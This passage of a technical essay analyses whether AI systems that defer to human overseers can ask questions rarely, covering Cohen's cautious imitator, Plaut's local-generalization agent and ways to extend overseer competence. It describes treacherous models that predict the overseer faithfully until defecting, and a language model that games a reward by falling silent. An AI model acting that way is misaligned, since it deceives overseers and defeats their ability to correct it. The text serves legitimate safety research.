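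B is usually far larger than that. The bound on losing the true model is useful only if α is smaller than w, in which case B exceeds 24 × |A| / w⁴. Doubling the number of equally plausible demonstrators multiplies this figure by 16. A full Bayesian predictor, which averages over all hypotheses and never asks questions, has an error bound that grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues called the dependence on α "unfortunate" and were unsure whether it could be improved.

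### The travel agent

Their toy example shows how far the bound can be from what happens. The demonstrator works for a high-end travel agency and has three fussy clients. When a client wants dinner, the demonstrator tells a colleague which of four features the restaurant should have: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and a setting that looks good on Instagram. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the choices vary from night to night. That makes 12 unknown probabilities with three options each, or 3¹² = 531,441 possible demonstrators. A client will leave the agency if they find clear evidence that somebody is picking restaurants with the wrong probabilities.

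Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator 20 times for 32,768 steps each. It asked an average of about 487 questions per run, asking at 1.5% of steps, and no client left. Clients request a restaurant at only three steps in eight, and there is nothing to decide at the others, so the imitator asked a question at roughly 4% of requests.

To compare this with Theorem 1, suppose all the models start with equal weight. There are 17 actions: the 16 combinations of features, plus doing nothing. The bound is then

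17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

An imitator that asked at every one of the 32,768 steps would still be far below the bound. Theorem 1 guarantees an average deferral rate of 1% only after about 2 × 10⁵⁶ steps. The bound is this large mostly because α is tiny, but it would still be about 3 × 10²⁵ if α were as large as w, and then nothing would guarantee that the true model is kept.

A rough calculation gives close to the observed number. If a feature has a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, each answer from the demonstrator doubles or halves the odds between the two values, and on average moves them toward the truth by a third of a doubling. The imitator drops the false value when its weight has fallen to about 10⁻¹⁴ of the true one's, which takes 46 or 47 halvings and therefore about 140 answers. Each answer covers all four features of one client, so three clients need about 420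 answers, plus some to allow for unlucky ones. By this estimate, halving α adds about three questions per client, whereas it multiplies the bound in Theorem 1 by eight.

The safety bounds also differ in strength. The bound on the risk of ever losing the true model is strong, at most 5 in a billion. Another theorem in the paper limits the probability of any bad event under the imitator, given its probability under the demonstrator, and assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. With the toy example's numbers, this limit is below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The theorem therefore covers events that the demonstrator would essentially never cause, but not one-in-a-million accidents.

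The imitator learns quickly here because the false models are often wrong, so nearly every answer counts against a large share of them. Theorem 1 must also cover cases where the false models are almost always right. In an extreme case that Cohen and colleagues describe, one model disagrees with the truth at the first step, another at the second, and so on, so each answer removes only one model.

### Why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply

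Under the impossibility theorem of Plaut and colleagues, an agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe with some mentor. Theorem 1 is consistent with this because its demonstrator stays the same however long the imitator runs, whereas the impossibility theorem needs a more complicated mentor for every longer run.

If the prior gives equal weight to all 2^10,000 mentors in the million-step example, w is 2^−10,000, and the bound in Theorem 1 is more than 2^40,000. The imitator could ask at all million steps and stay well within that bound. So the guarantee that questions become rare is useful in practice only if the learner gives the true overseer a reasonable weight early on.

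Some guarantees depend on the set of possible policies instead of a prior. *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning* (Hanneke, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that must act optimally and can query an expert. The learner's guarantees depend on the "eluder dimension" of the set of policies, which is roughly the length of the longest series of situations in which no answer can be deduced from the earlier ones. For the rule with one forbidden setting out of 1,024, this length is about a thousand. A prior can improve on this only if it favours the right overseer.

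### Christiano and Cohen on the number of questions

Christiano and Cohen argued in 2021 about how much weight a learner would give to the true model of a real person. Their discussion is in the comments below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post in which Cohen presented the imitator.

Christiano began with a variant of the puzzle's 1,024 models, in which N equally plausible models each make one unusual prediction over N decisions. A different model makes its unusual prediction at each decision, and a safe learner has to ask every time because that prediction may be right. It therefore asks N questions, which equals 1/w. Christiano thought that for a real human w was probably less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. If so, a bound proportional to 1/w is too large to be useful, and one that grows with the fourth power of 1/w is larger still.

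Cohen agreed that the number of questions can't be lower than 1/w in such a case, but called the case "preposterous" as a picture of how learning would start. If the learner first observes a paragraph of someone's writing, at least half of the models that started with more weight than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as each observation eliminates half of those that remain, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, as with the travel agent.

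That is a huge improvement, but the base-2 logarithm of 2 to the power of 10¹⁴ is still 10¹⁴. If each answer eliminated only half of the remaining models, the learner would need about 10¹⁴ answers, which no overseer could supply. Cohen's reply therefore works only if each answer eliminates far more than half of the models, or if the learner can study a long record of the overseer's behaviour before it starts. The 2022 paper suggests the second option, in which the imitator first watches the demonstrator for many steps and then uses its posterior as its new prior, with a much larger w.

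### Models that wait before they deviate

Watching the overseer doesn't help against *treacherous* models, which are hypotheses that predict the overseer correctly until a false prediction would do serious damage. A prior over all computer programs includes programs that simulate intelligent agents. Such an agent could predict the overseer well to keep its weight high, then make one false prediction to further a goal of its own. Until then, the overseer's ordinary behaviour would provide no evidence against it.

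Cohen accepted that the easy phase might end once the only serious rivals left were treacherous models, each set to defect at its own moment. By then, Cohen argued, the true model's weight would have risen far above 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, to roughly its prior weight divided by the combined prior weight of the treacherous models. Cohen thought it would be acceptable for the number of questions to grow in proportion to the inverse of this ratio.

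Christiano objected, as he had to Kosoy's rule, that the treacherous models might outweigh the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Under a natural prior, a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length. If the models are a trillion bits long, a difference of only 100 bits, or one part in ten billion, produces a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Christiano would have been surprised if the shortest accurate model and the shortest treacherous one were closer in length than that.

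Cohen replied that the difference probably favours the accurate model. A treacherous model has to work out what the overseer would do and then decide when to deviate, so the first part alone should be a shorter program. Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A compact simulation of an intelligent agent might therefore produce an accurate model of the overseer that would take far more bits to write out directly.

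Cohen also pointed out that the number of questions depends on how many treacherous models there are, not on how much weight each one has. A single treacherous model with a thousand times the weight of the true model takes only one question to expose. Christiano replied, and Cohen conceded, that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, then about 2¹⁰⁰ others are also short enough to matter, because there are about that many ways to pad the shorter program with useless bits.

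Cohen also argued that treacherous models tend to err at similar moments. Some moments offer far more influence over the world than others, so many of the models should err at the same ones, and one question exposes every model that errs at that step. Spreading out their errors could exhaust the overseer, but no single model gains anything by erring at a worse moment to help the rest.

Christiano thought competent treacherous models would avoid moments when many others would deviate, because the learner is likely to ask then. Suppose there are a billion such models and the overseer can answer a billion questions. If the learner never asks at one of the billion best opportunities to deviate, some model could have used it, so the overseer should expect to lose at least what the least valuable of those opportunities is worth. Cohen objected that the learner doesn't have to guess which moments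 are dangerous, because it asks whenever a model with enough weight deviates. If α is low enough to keep the true model in the set, the learner asks about every deviation, however valuable the opportunity.

Cohen seems to be right about safety here, but an imitator that catches every deviation may have to ask a great many questions. Cohen himself said that a treacherous model would have a reason to wait, since the operators might quietly raise α after the billionth question. Raising α reduces questions in the same way as raising the penalty for asking them. The learner asks less because it no longer takes some hypotheses seriously, and the true one may be among them.

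Neither Christiano nor Cohen had a proof. Christiano noted that if the hope depends on the easy phase, Theorem 1 is of little help and somebody needs to analyse that phase formally. Cohen agreed, but suspected that the resulting theorem might only restate the informal argument as an extra assumption. Nobody in the discussion could say how much weight a realistic prior gives to treacherous models, or how closely their errors would cluster. The true worst case is also unknown, somewhere between the 1/w questions that Christiano's case requires and the fourth power of 1/w in Theorem 1.

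### Rare questions at unpredictable times

Cohen cared about the long-run share of steps at which the imitator asks, rather than the total number of questions. By that standard, a treacherous model that waits a very long time is harmless, because it prompts only one question in a long stretch. The long-run share is also what matters for a query budget, provided someone is always there to answer.

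Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought the timing of the questions made the approach unworkable. His *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) discusses the general method of acting only when a group of hypotheses agree. A treacherous hypothesis can't make such a system do anything that the honest ones rule out, but it can make the system ask a question by disagreeing. It could do this when the overseer is likely to answer badly, or when waiting for an answer is itself dangerous. For example, a self-driving car might stop to ask a question while swerving to avoid a crash.

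The overseer may have to be available at any point in the future, even if questions are very rare. The system could be kept in a safe place until it has asked all its questions, but Demski points out that this could take longer than any computable function of the hypotheses' length. A program can agree with the truth until some unrelated calculation finishes, and only then deviate. The longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops is the "busy beaver" number for that length, which grows faster than any computable function.

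In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about unprecedented events. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so simple events keep happening for the first time for a very long time. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions however much data their developers collect.

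Such surprises lead to questions. One hypothesis might be that the overseer behaves as usual until some event first occurs, and differently afterwards. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 30 extra bits, the hypothesis has about 2⁻³⁰ of the true model's weight. With an α of 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator keeps any such hypothesis that needs up to about 46 extra bits. When the event occurs, the kept models make different predictions, and the imitator may have to ask the overseer.

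This makes it important for the learner to start with a large w. If α had to be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, almost any new circumstance would be simple enough to raise a question, and the imitator would defer nearly everything for as long as anyone could run it. These theorems also concern an imitator, which has no ideas of its own that would lead it into circumstances the demonstrator would have avoided.

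### Approximating the imitator

Ordinary Bayesian prediction makes few errors without asking questions, but the 2024 paper argues that it fails when a capable system pursues reward and the imitator is there only to keep the system close to human behaviour. In a new situation, an ordinary imitator doesn't know enough to rule out some actions that humans would never take, so it has to leave some probability on them. The system can then seek out those actions. In the paper's experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited how far the model's behaviour over a whole conversation could depart from that of the original model. It learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward.

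Cohen and colleagues (2024) show that the cautious imitator from 2022 would avoid this problem, because it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does as long as the true model is in its set. They repeat the bound on the cubed query probabilities without tightening it, and they list the continuing need for human help as a limitation. They could not test the idea because nobody knows how to approximate this imitator with a practical amount of computation.

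One option is to train many neural networks and ask the overseer whenever they disagree. The 2024 paper considers this a possible step forward but is reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the hypotheses that matter. Demski explains why they might not. A hundred networks take a hundred times as much computation as one, and if only one training run in ten thousand produced a trustworthy network, the group would need about ten thousand networks. Even that assumes the runs fail independently, but networks trained in the same way probably share the same faults. They would then agree on a wrong answer, and the low deferral rate would reflect shared error.

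Realizability is another obstacle. Cohen argued in the 2021 post that it is a reasonable assumption for imitation, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Demski replied that the imitator would need an enormous number of candidate models to include an exact model of a person, at least 10¹⁰⁰ on a deliberately low estimate, and that a merely good model will sometimes predict less well than another that happens to guess right. The 2022 paper acknowledges that there will always be some mismatch between a real demonstrator and a computational model of one. It suggests that a close approximation would plausibly be enough, but does not prove it.

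Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference because it becomes intractable in complex environments. Their agent relies on local generalization instead, so it only has to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

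## The case that questions become rare once situations resemble earlier ones

An overseer who has approved deleting one directory of old logs will probably approve deleting a similar one. A predictor that can measure how similar two situations are can reuse the first answer without considering every possible model of the overseer. It then has to ask only about situations unlike any it has asked about before, and in a limited world these should eventually run out.

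In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) proved that their agent does almost as well as its mentor and asks for help on a smaller share of steps the longer it runs. The theorem strengthens a result that Plaut and colleagues published in 2025 alongside their impossibility theorem.

### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent has a default learner, which guesses what the mentor would do, and a record of earlier situations with the mentor's answers. At each step:

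1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its record for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If there is no such situation, or if it is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor says, and adds the case to its record.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action.

It also asks at random steps, k times on average in a run of T steps, to give the default learner something to learn from.

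For an approval predictor, a situation is a proposed action and its context, and the overseer's answer is yes or no. Suppose the coding agent wants to delete a directory of 40-day-old logs, and the default learner predicts approval. The predictor looks for the most similar deletion the overseer has approved. If that was a deletion of 35-day-old logs on the same server, the new deletion goes ahead. A similar deletion the overseer refused doesn't count, because it isn't evidence that approval would be safe.

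As in Christiano's design for consulting a human at random, the agent doesn't wait for answers to its random questions. It waits only when it asks about an unfamiliar situation.

### Local generalization

Reusing an answer is safe only under local generalization, which the impossibility theorem also assumes. To state it exactly, describe each situation by n numbers, so that any two situations s and s′ have a distance ‖s − s′‖ between them. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in situation s, and let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a causes no catastrophe there. The assumption is that for some constant L and all s and s′,

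|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

If L is 1 and two situations are 0.001 apart, reusing the mentor's answer from one situation in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the mentor always picks the safest action, the assumption follows from the more familiar assumption that each action's risk changes gradually as the situation changes.

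Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded size as a single number would violate local generalization, but a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent has to be able to compute the distance to the nearest recorded case, but it doesn't need to know this description or L.

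This flexibility makes the assumption easier to satisfy in theory than in practice. The assumption always holds if the description places situations far apart whenever confusing them would be dangerous. But whoever constructs that description has to know where the overseer's verdict changes, which is what the predictor is trying to learn. For example, two log directories may have the same age, size and location, and differ only because another team still reads one of them. If the description leaves out who reads the logs, it places the two directories almost no distance apart, and the predictor approves deleting both.

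### How complicated the mentor may be

The agent must also know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, so the theorem assumes realizability, as the Bayesian results do. Each policy gives a fixed answer in each situation, which rules out erratic mentors. The set must be simple enough to learn, and this condition has two versions.

One version requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best learner to make when the learner must always answer and then sees the correct answer. The dimension is 1 for the rule with one forbidden setting and 10 for a spending limit with 1,024 possible values. Under this condition, situations may arrive in any order and may depend on everything the agent has done so far, as a policy's proposals do.

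However, some sets of very simple rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension. If a spending limit can be any real number, the set of possible rules has a VC dimension of only 1, but an adversary can keep proposing amounts in the middle of the range where the limit could still lie and make the learner wrong every time.

The other version of the condition therefore requires only a finite VC dimension but restricts how concentrated the distribution of situations can be. At each step, no group of situations may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline, such as the uniform distribution. If σ is 1, every situation comes from the baseline itself. If σ is 0.01, an adversary can make some situations up to 100 times as likely, but still can't narrow them down to the exact limit. A policy that searches for the edge of what its overseer allows might not satisfy this condition,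 since it concentrates its proposals in an ever narrower range.

### Few mistakes, each of them small

Neither the default learner nor the distance test would be enough alone. The default learner makes few mistakes, but any of them could be a catastrophe. Copying the nearest answer keeps each mistake small, but near the boundary between approval and refusal the agent could repeat a small mistake at every step. Its losses could then reach T × L × ε, so keeping them small would require ε to be far smaller than 1/T. Even if all situations lay on a line of length 1, the agent could need more than T questions to have a recorded case that close to every point.

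Together, they limit both the number of mistakes and the harm from each. With a Littlestone dimension of d, the default learner makes at most d mistakes on the k random steps from which it learns, and so at most about d × T/k over the whole run. The distance test ensures that each mistake costs at most L × ε. The total loss is therefore at most

L × ε × d × T/k.

The number of questions is at most the sum of three terms: the k random questions, one question for each of the default learner's mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations in which the default learner was right. In this third group, any two situations with the same answer are more than ε apart. Only a limited number of points this far apart fit into a bounded region, and in n dimensions the limit is proportional to (D/ε)ⁿ, where D is the *diameter*, the largest distance between any two situations in the run.

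Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Their Theorem 6 then gives these bounds, up to constant factors:

- **Questions:** T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)
- **Regret:** L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

Here d is the Littlestone or VC dimension, and Dⁿ is its average over runs. The terms with σ disappear under the Littlestone condition. Regret is the sum, over all steps, of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The same argument limits how far the agent's chance of getting through the whole run safely can fall below the mentor's.

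Suppose n, L and D are all 1, there are two possible actions, and the Littlestone dimension is 10. In a run of a million steps, k is about 31,600 and ε is 0.001. The agent makes at most 316 mistakes on average, and each lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001, so that chance is at most 32 percentage points below the mentor's. The agent asks at no more than about 34,000 steps, or 3.4%, and at most about 2,300 of these questions make it wait. In a run of a trillion steps, the gap is at most 1 percentage point and the agent asks at about 0.1% of steps.

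The agent chooses k and ε at the start, based on the length of the run. Its total risk can't shrink during the run. The theorem instead compares runs of different lengths, and longer runs have more cautious settings and a lower rate of questions.

### A spending limit that can be any number

The 2025 paper gives another algorithm for situations that vary along a single line. It works even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite and an adversary picks every situation, provided the mentor's answer changes only a limited number of times along the line. With a spending limit, for example, the answer changes once, from approval below the limit to refusal above it.

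The algorithm divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each interval it visits, and reuses the answer there. After using an interval many times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in a half where it has no answer. It can make mistakes only in an interval that contains a switch from one answer to the other. With K segments and an initial interval length of 1/g, Plaut and colleagues prove that the algorithm asks at most (D + 4) × g questions and has regret of at most 2LKT/g².

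With two segments, a line of length 1 and L = 1, the algorithm can keep regret below 1% over a million steps with at most 100,000 questions, or 10% of steps. Over a trillion steps, it needs at most 100 million questions, or 0.01% of steps.

The interval algorithm stops asking because it assumes that going a few cents over the spending limit does hardly any harm. A KWIK learner can't match this and may have to ask about every small increase in spending. The interval algorithm therefore counters the argument that past answers don't settle whether new actions are acceptable, but only for overseers whose limits can be slightly exceeded with hardly any harm.

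### When actions can't be undone

Both of these guarantees compare the agent with the mentor in the same situations. But an early action can change which situations come later. In an example that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", one action leads permanently to a reward of 1 per step and the other to a reward of 0. An agent that can learn only by trying actions can't guarantee a good outcome. If it were compared only with what the mentor would do from its current position, it would count as a success even in Hell, where every action is equally good.

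Plaut and colleagues therefore compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Their Theorem 10 covers environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. The same algorithm, with the same settings, has a total regret of order

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

so the average loss per step tends to zero. The bound on questions is unchanged. Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, assumed a finite number of states, in which case a long enough run allows an agent to ask about every one.

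Local generalization now has to apply to the consequences of actions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the possible next states must be nearly the same as if it took the mentor's action for the current state.

The proof relies on the fact that the agent never observes how safe its actions are. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the earlier bound holds for every definition at once. Plaut and colleagues take an arbitrary set of states and define catastrophe as landing outside it. Applying the bound at each step shows that the agent's probability of being in any set of states is always close to the mentor's, differing by at most R, the bound on regret in the catastrophe model. The states the agent reaches therefore lower its expected reward by at most R per step. Its wrong actions in those states add a further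 loss, which also becomes negligible per step.

This gives more protection than the theorem about bad events for Cohen's imitator, which covered only extremely rare events in the travel-agent example. If R is 0.01, an event with a probability of one in a million under the mentor has a probability of at most about 1% under the agent, which is still up to 10,000 times as likely. With n = 1, L = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 10, as above, R falls to one in a million only in runs of about 10²⁸ steps.

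### The price of each extra dimension

When a situation is described by n numbers, the share of steps at which the agent asks falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving that share takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times as many for n = 1 and about 4.2 million times as many for n = 10.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Increase in steps needed to halve the rate | T^(−1/(2n+2)) after a billion steps | Steps until it falls to 1% |
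|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times | 0.6% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 64 times | 3.2% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 4,096 times | 18% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 4.2 million times | 39% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁶⁰ times | 90% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These percentages are a minimum as well as a worst-case bound, so they don't exaggerate the way the imitator's bound and many other worst-case bounds do. Under the published settings, the random questions alone make up this share of all steps. An agent that describes each situation with ten numbers would ask at 39% or more of its first billion steps. At 10,000 actions a day, those steps would take 274 years.

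A policy that takes more actions also generates more questions, even though a smaller share of its actions prompt one. If it takes ten times as many actions in the same period, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) grows by a factor of 5.6 in one dimension and 9 in ten. In ten dimensions, the falling rate would therefore barely help an overseer who can answer only a fixed number of questions in that period.

A realistic description of a coding agent's proposals would surely need more than ten numbers, and language models represent text with thousands. But the situations that arise may vary in far fewer ways, and a designer who knew this could choose k and ε to match. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. They suggest starting the agent with a set of the mentor's past decisions, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

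The algorithm isn't practical yet. In the version for smoothed situations, the default learner keeps a weight for each policy on a list that can have up to (41T)^d entries. With a VC dimension d of 10 and T equal to a million steps, that limit is about 10⁷⁶. The distance test avoids Bayesian inference, but this default learner has a similar computational problem. A neural network could replace it, but nobody has a comparable bound on the number of mistakes a network would make.

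### Policies that keep moving into new territory

The bound on questions includes Dⁿ, which depends on how far the situations spread. If they stay within a fixed region, D is a constant and doesn't affect the long-run trend. But a policy that keeps improving may keep reaching situations outside that region, which would increase D.

Suppose D grows like T^g for some g above zero. Under the published settings, the bound in Theorem 6 then grows like

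T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × T^(ng).

This grows more slowly than T only if ng is less than 1/(2n + 2), so g must be below 1/(2n(n + 1)). That limit is 1/4 in one dimension and 1/220 in ten. In ten dimensions, the range could therefore grow by only about 6% if the run were a million times as long.

Plaut and colleagues simplified Theorem 6 at the cost of a looser bound, and the more general Theorem 5 allows faster growth. It bounds the number of questions, up to constant factors, by

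k + (number of mistakes) + (number of actions) × (D/ε)ⁿ.

With the same k and ε, the last term grows like T^(ng + n/(n+1)), so g only has to be below 1/(n(n + 1)). Choosing k and ε differently raises the limit on g further. The paper doesn't derive this higher limit, but it follows from Theorem 5 under the Littlestone condition. Let k = T^a and ε = T^(−b), with a between 0 and 1 and b above 0.

- The default learner makes at most about d × T^(1−a) mistakes, so regret is at most of order T^(1−a−b). It tends to zero if b > 1 − a.
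- The random questions grow like T^a and the mistakes like T^(1−a), both of which are slower than T.
- The questions about unfamiliar situations grow at most like T^(n(g+b)), which is slower than T if b < 1/n − g.

A suitable b therefore exists if 1 − a < 1/n − g. Since a can be as close to 1 as necessary, this condition can be met for any g below 1/n. This means that the volume the policy explores, which scales as Dⁿ, must grow more slowly than the number of steps it takes, T.

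Close to this limit, the rate of questions falls very slowly. Under the same conditions, the bound on the rate can't fall faster than about T^(−(1−ng)/(n+1)). With two dimensions and g = 0.4, halving the bound takes at least 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times as many steps, compared with 8 times as many if the range stays fixed.

If g is 1/n or more, this bound no longer guarantees that questions become rare, but they still might, because the diameter can greatly overstate the volume. For example, a policy might move along a single line through a ten-dimensional space. Even if D grew like the square root of T, far above the limit, the line would hold only about D/ε well-separated points, and the agent could still ask ever more rarely.

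Under some policies, this algorithm still asks every time, because each proposal is further than ε from all earlier ones. It asks even when the answer is obvious. An overseer who has refused to spend $1,000 will also refuse $2,000 and $3,000, but the algorithm asks about each because it uses only distance to decide. A predictor that accounted for spending limits would stop asking.

The theorem shows that questions become rare if novelty becomes rare, but it gives no reason to expect novelty to become rare for policies that keep improving. The smoothed version has the same gap. If a better policy moves into a region with a probability of one in a thousand under the baseline, and stays there, 1/σ is at least 1,000.

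### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

All of this assumes that the agent can measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which recognizes inputs unlike those a model was trained on. They describe building such a detector as a major open problem.

Overestimating distances is less harmful than underestimating them. If a detector exaggerates distances, the agent asks unnecessary questions. If it always reports at least a tenth of the true distance, the guarantee still holds with L ten times as large. But if it sometimes reports almost no distance between situations that are far apart, there is no limit on how much harm a mistake can do.

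Existing detectors do make this dangerous kind of error. Many compare a new input with training examples using features learned by a neural network. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that such methods easily recognize inputs very different from the training data but do poorly on those only slightly different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that some of these errors are unavoidable, because the network may not have learned the features that distinguish the new inputs, and because the best way to measure distance depends on those inputs, which nobody has in advance. The log directory that another team still reads is such a case, because a network that has never had to predict who reads a file is unlikely to have learned to represent that information.

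Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, builds a wider research programme on the same principle, that an agent should notice when it is in unfamiliar territory and then act cautiously. Plaut starts from the claim that no amount of training can settle every case. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface always clear of other objects might later find a vase there. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so somebody has to tell it. Since people can't supervise every system constantly, Plaut wants agents to ask for supervision when they need it and to do something safe, such as taking no action, until help arrives.

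One of the agenda's open questions is whether standard detectors in effect measure similarity in a way that satisfies local generalization. If they do, the theorems would be relevant to systems that people can build. Early evidence is discouraging. In a video-game experiment by Plaut and others, the more sophisticated detectors did no better than asking for help at random.

Plaut accepts that asking for help may become unworkable when there are too many agents for each supervisor. In the agenda, Plaut answers that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without being able to supervise them at least partially. This may be good advice, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions supervisors must answer for deferral to work. When there are more questions than they can answer, following the advice means not using the agent. Plaut expects commercial pressure to push companies into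 deploying such agents anyway, and therefore also studies agents that have nobody to ask.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, model an agent of this kind. At each step, it either follows a policy that works well in familiar situations or abstains, which always scores 0. Following the policy scores at most 1, with no lower limit, and the score changes gradually as situations become less familiar. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, the agent can explore cautiously outwards from familiar ones, and its average loss compared with the best possible choices tends to zero.

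The argument fails if every situation is far from anything familiar. Liaw and Plaut consider a run of T steps in which every situation is at distance T from anything familiar. In one possible world, the policy earns 1 everywhere, and in another, its reward falls from 1 by L per unit of distance. For a run of 1,000 steps and L = 1, trying the policy once loses 999 in the bad world, and never trying it forgoes 1,000 in the good one. The agent can't learn which world it is in by abstaining, so no algorithm can do well in both. An agent whose overseer has no time left for questions faces the same choice.

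## The case that overseers' competence can be extended fast enough

Overseers can improve along with the policy, though so far we have treated them as fixed. With better tools, assistants and training, they can learn to judge new kinds of action, and the approval predictor can learn from those judgments. The competence region then grows, and the deferral rate depends on whether that region grows as fast as the policy's range of actions.

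### A race between two growth rates

Suppose the policy's range of actions doubles every year. The competence region covers 95% of that range at the start and grows by half each year. If the policy uses its whole range evenly, the share of its actions inside the region is multiplied by 1.5/2 = 0.75 each year. After four years it is

0.95 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.30.

At the start the predictor deferred 500 of every 10,000 actions. Now it defers about 7,000, even though the competence region is five times its original size.

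In the long run, coverage depends only on how fast the region grows relative to the policy's range. Coverage falls just as quickly if the range quadruples every year and the region triples. If the range doubles every year and the region grows by 90%, coverage is still 77% after four years but only 57% after ten. If the region grows even slightly faster than the range, it eventually covers everything the policy does.

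This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured either growth rate, and a real policy probably repeats familiar actions far more often than it tries things at the edge of its abilities, which would slow the decline.

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, makes a similar argument using a principle from cybernetics, that an oversight system needs at least as much variety as the behaviour it regulates. The variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while human capacity is fixed, so unaided human oversight must eventually fail. But a little knowledge can be enough to judge a great many behaviours. For example, a predictor that knows an overseer's spending limit can judge every possible amount. The framework's remedy is to expand what people can judge and narrow what agents can do.

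### Breaking questions into smaller ones

An overseer who can't answer a question may still be able to answer parts of it. Christiano's example, from the harder version of the prediction puzzle, is counting the prime numbers with 100 binary digits. There are far too many to count one by one. But the primes that begin with 10 are those that begin with 100 plus those that begin with 101, and each of these groups splits the same way. At each level, a person only has to ask for two smaller counts and add them, until the question is whether one particular number is prime. In principle, someone who can add two numbers and test whether one number is prime can vouch for a total that depends on roughly 10³⁰ smaller answers.

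In practice, the predictor has to supply most of the smaller answers, and its mistakes can spread. Suppose it gives an absurdly high count for the primes that begin with 100100. If it can also predict that it would give this answer, its count for those that begin with 10010 will be too high, and so on up to the total. The overseer can't check every branch, but could find the mistake in about 100 checks if told at each split which half was wrong. Some proposals have a second AI system do this by arguing against the answer. Christiano wrote that the whole approach would face a real challenge if nobody can find a way to catch such errors with few human answers.

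Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, questioned whether an overseer restricted to small questions can know enough. In a discussion with Christiano, Dai asked how much a system built on such overseers could safely learn about understanding language, modelling its users and noticing ambiguity. If it couldn't model users nearly as well as a typical person can, Dai argued, it would either make many more mistakes than a human assistant or have to refuse every request that depended on understanding the user, which amounts to deferring.

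Another participant argued that much of what matters in a judgement is tacit. The founders of a company may want a chief executive who fits its culture, but find it almost impossible to explain to an outsider what that means. If their judgement has to pass through many assistants who don't share this understanding, the assistants may badly distort it.

Christiano replied that such examples show how much people know implicitly, but not that a safe AI must represent the world as people do. Christiano expected catastrophes from subtle, well-intentioned mistakes to be rare, and saw no clear reason why a human-level AI would be worse than people at modelling people. Christiano hoped that experiments in breaking up complex tasks would settle part of the disagreement.

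Christiano was defending the safety of the approach, but a system can be safe and still ask too many questions. It can also miss an important question. If the coding agent proposes deleting old logs from a shared server, an overseer can check separately whether any program has the files open, whether any script mentions the directory and whether a backup exists. Each part is easy to judge. But only somebody who knows how the company works would think to ask whether people on another team read the logs by hand. If nobody asks, the overseer could answer every other question correctly and still be wrong to approve the deletion.

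*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that once reviewers can no longer judge every change to a program, they should instead judge the decisions and contracts that each change has to satisfy. These are short and stable, and there are far fewer of them than changes. The number of human judgements would then depend on how often these rules change, not on how many actions the AI takes. The paper labels this proposal an opinion, and it works only if a machine can reliably check each change against the rules.

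### Mechanical checking

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from accepted axioms, so people can accept the proof without following the argument or trusting whoever wrote it.

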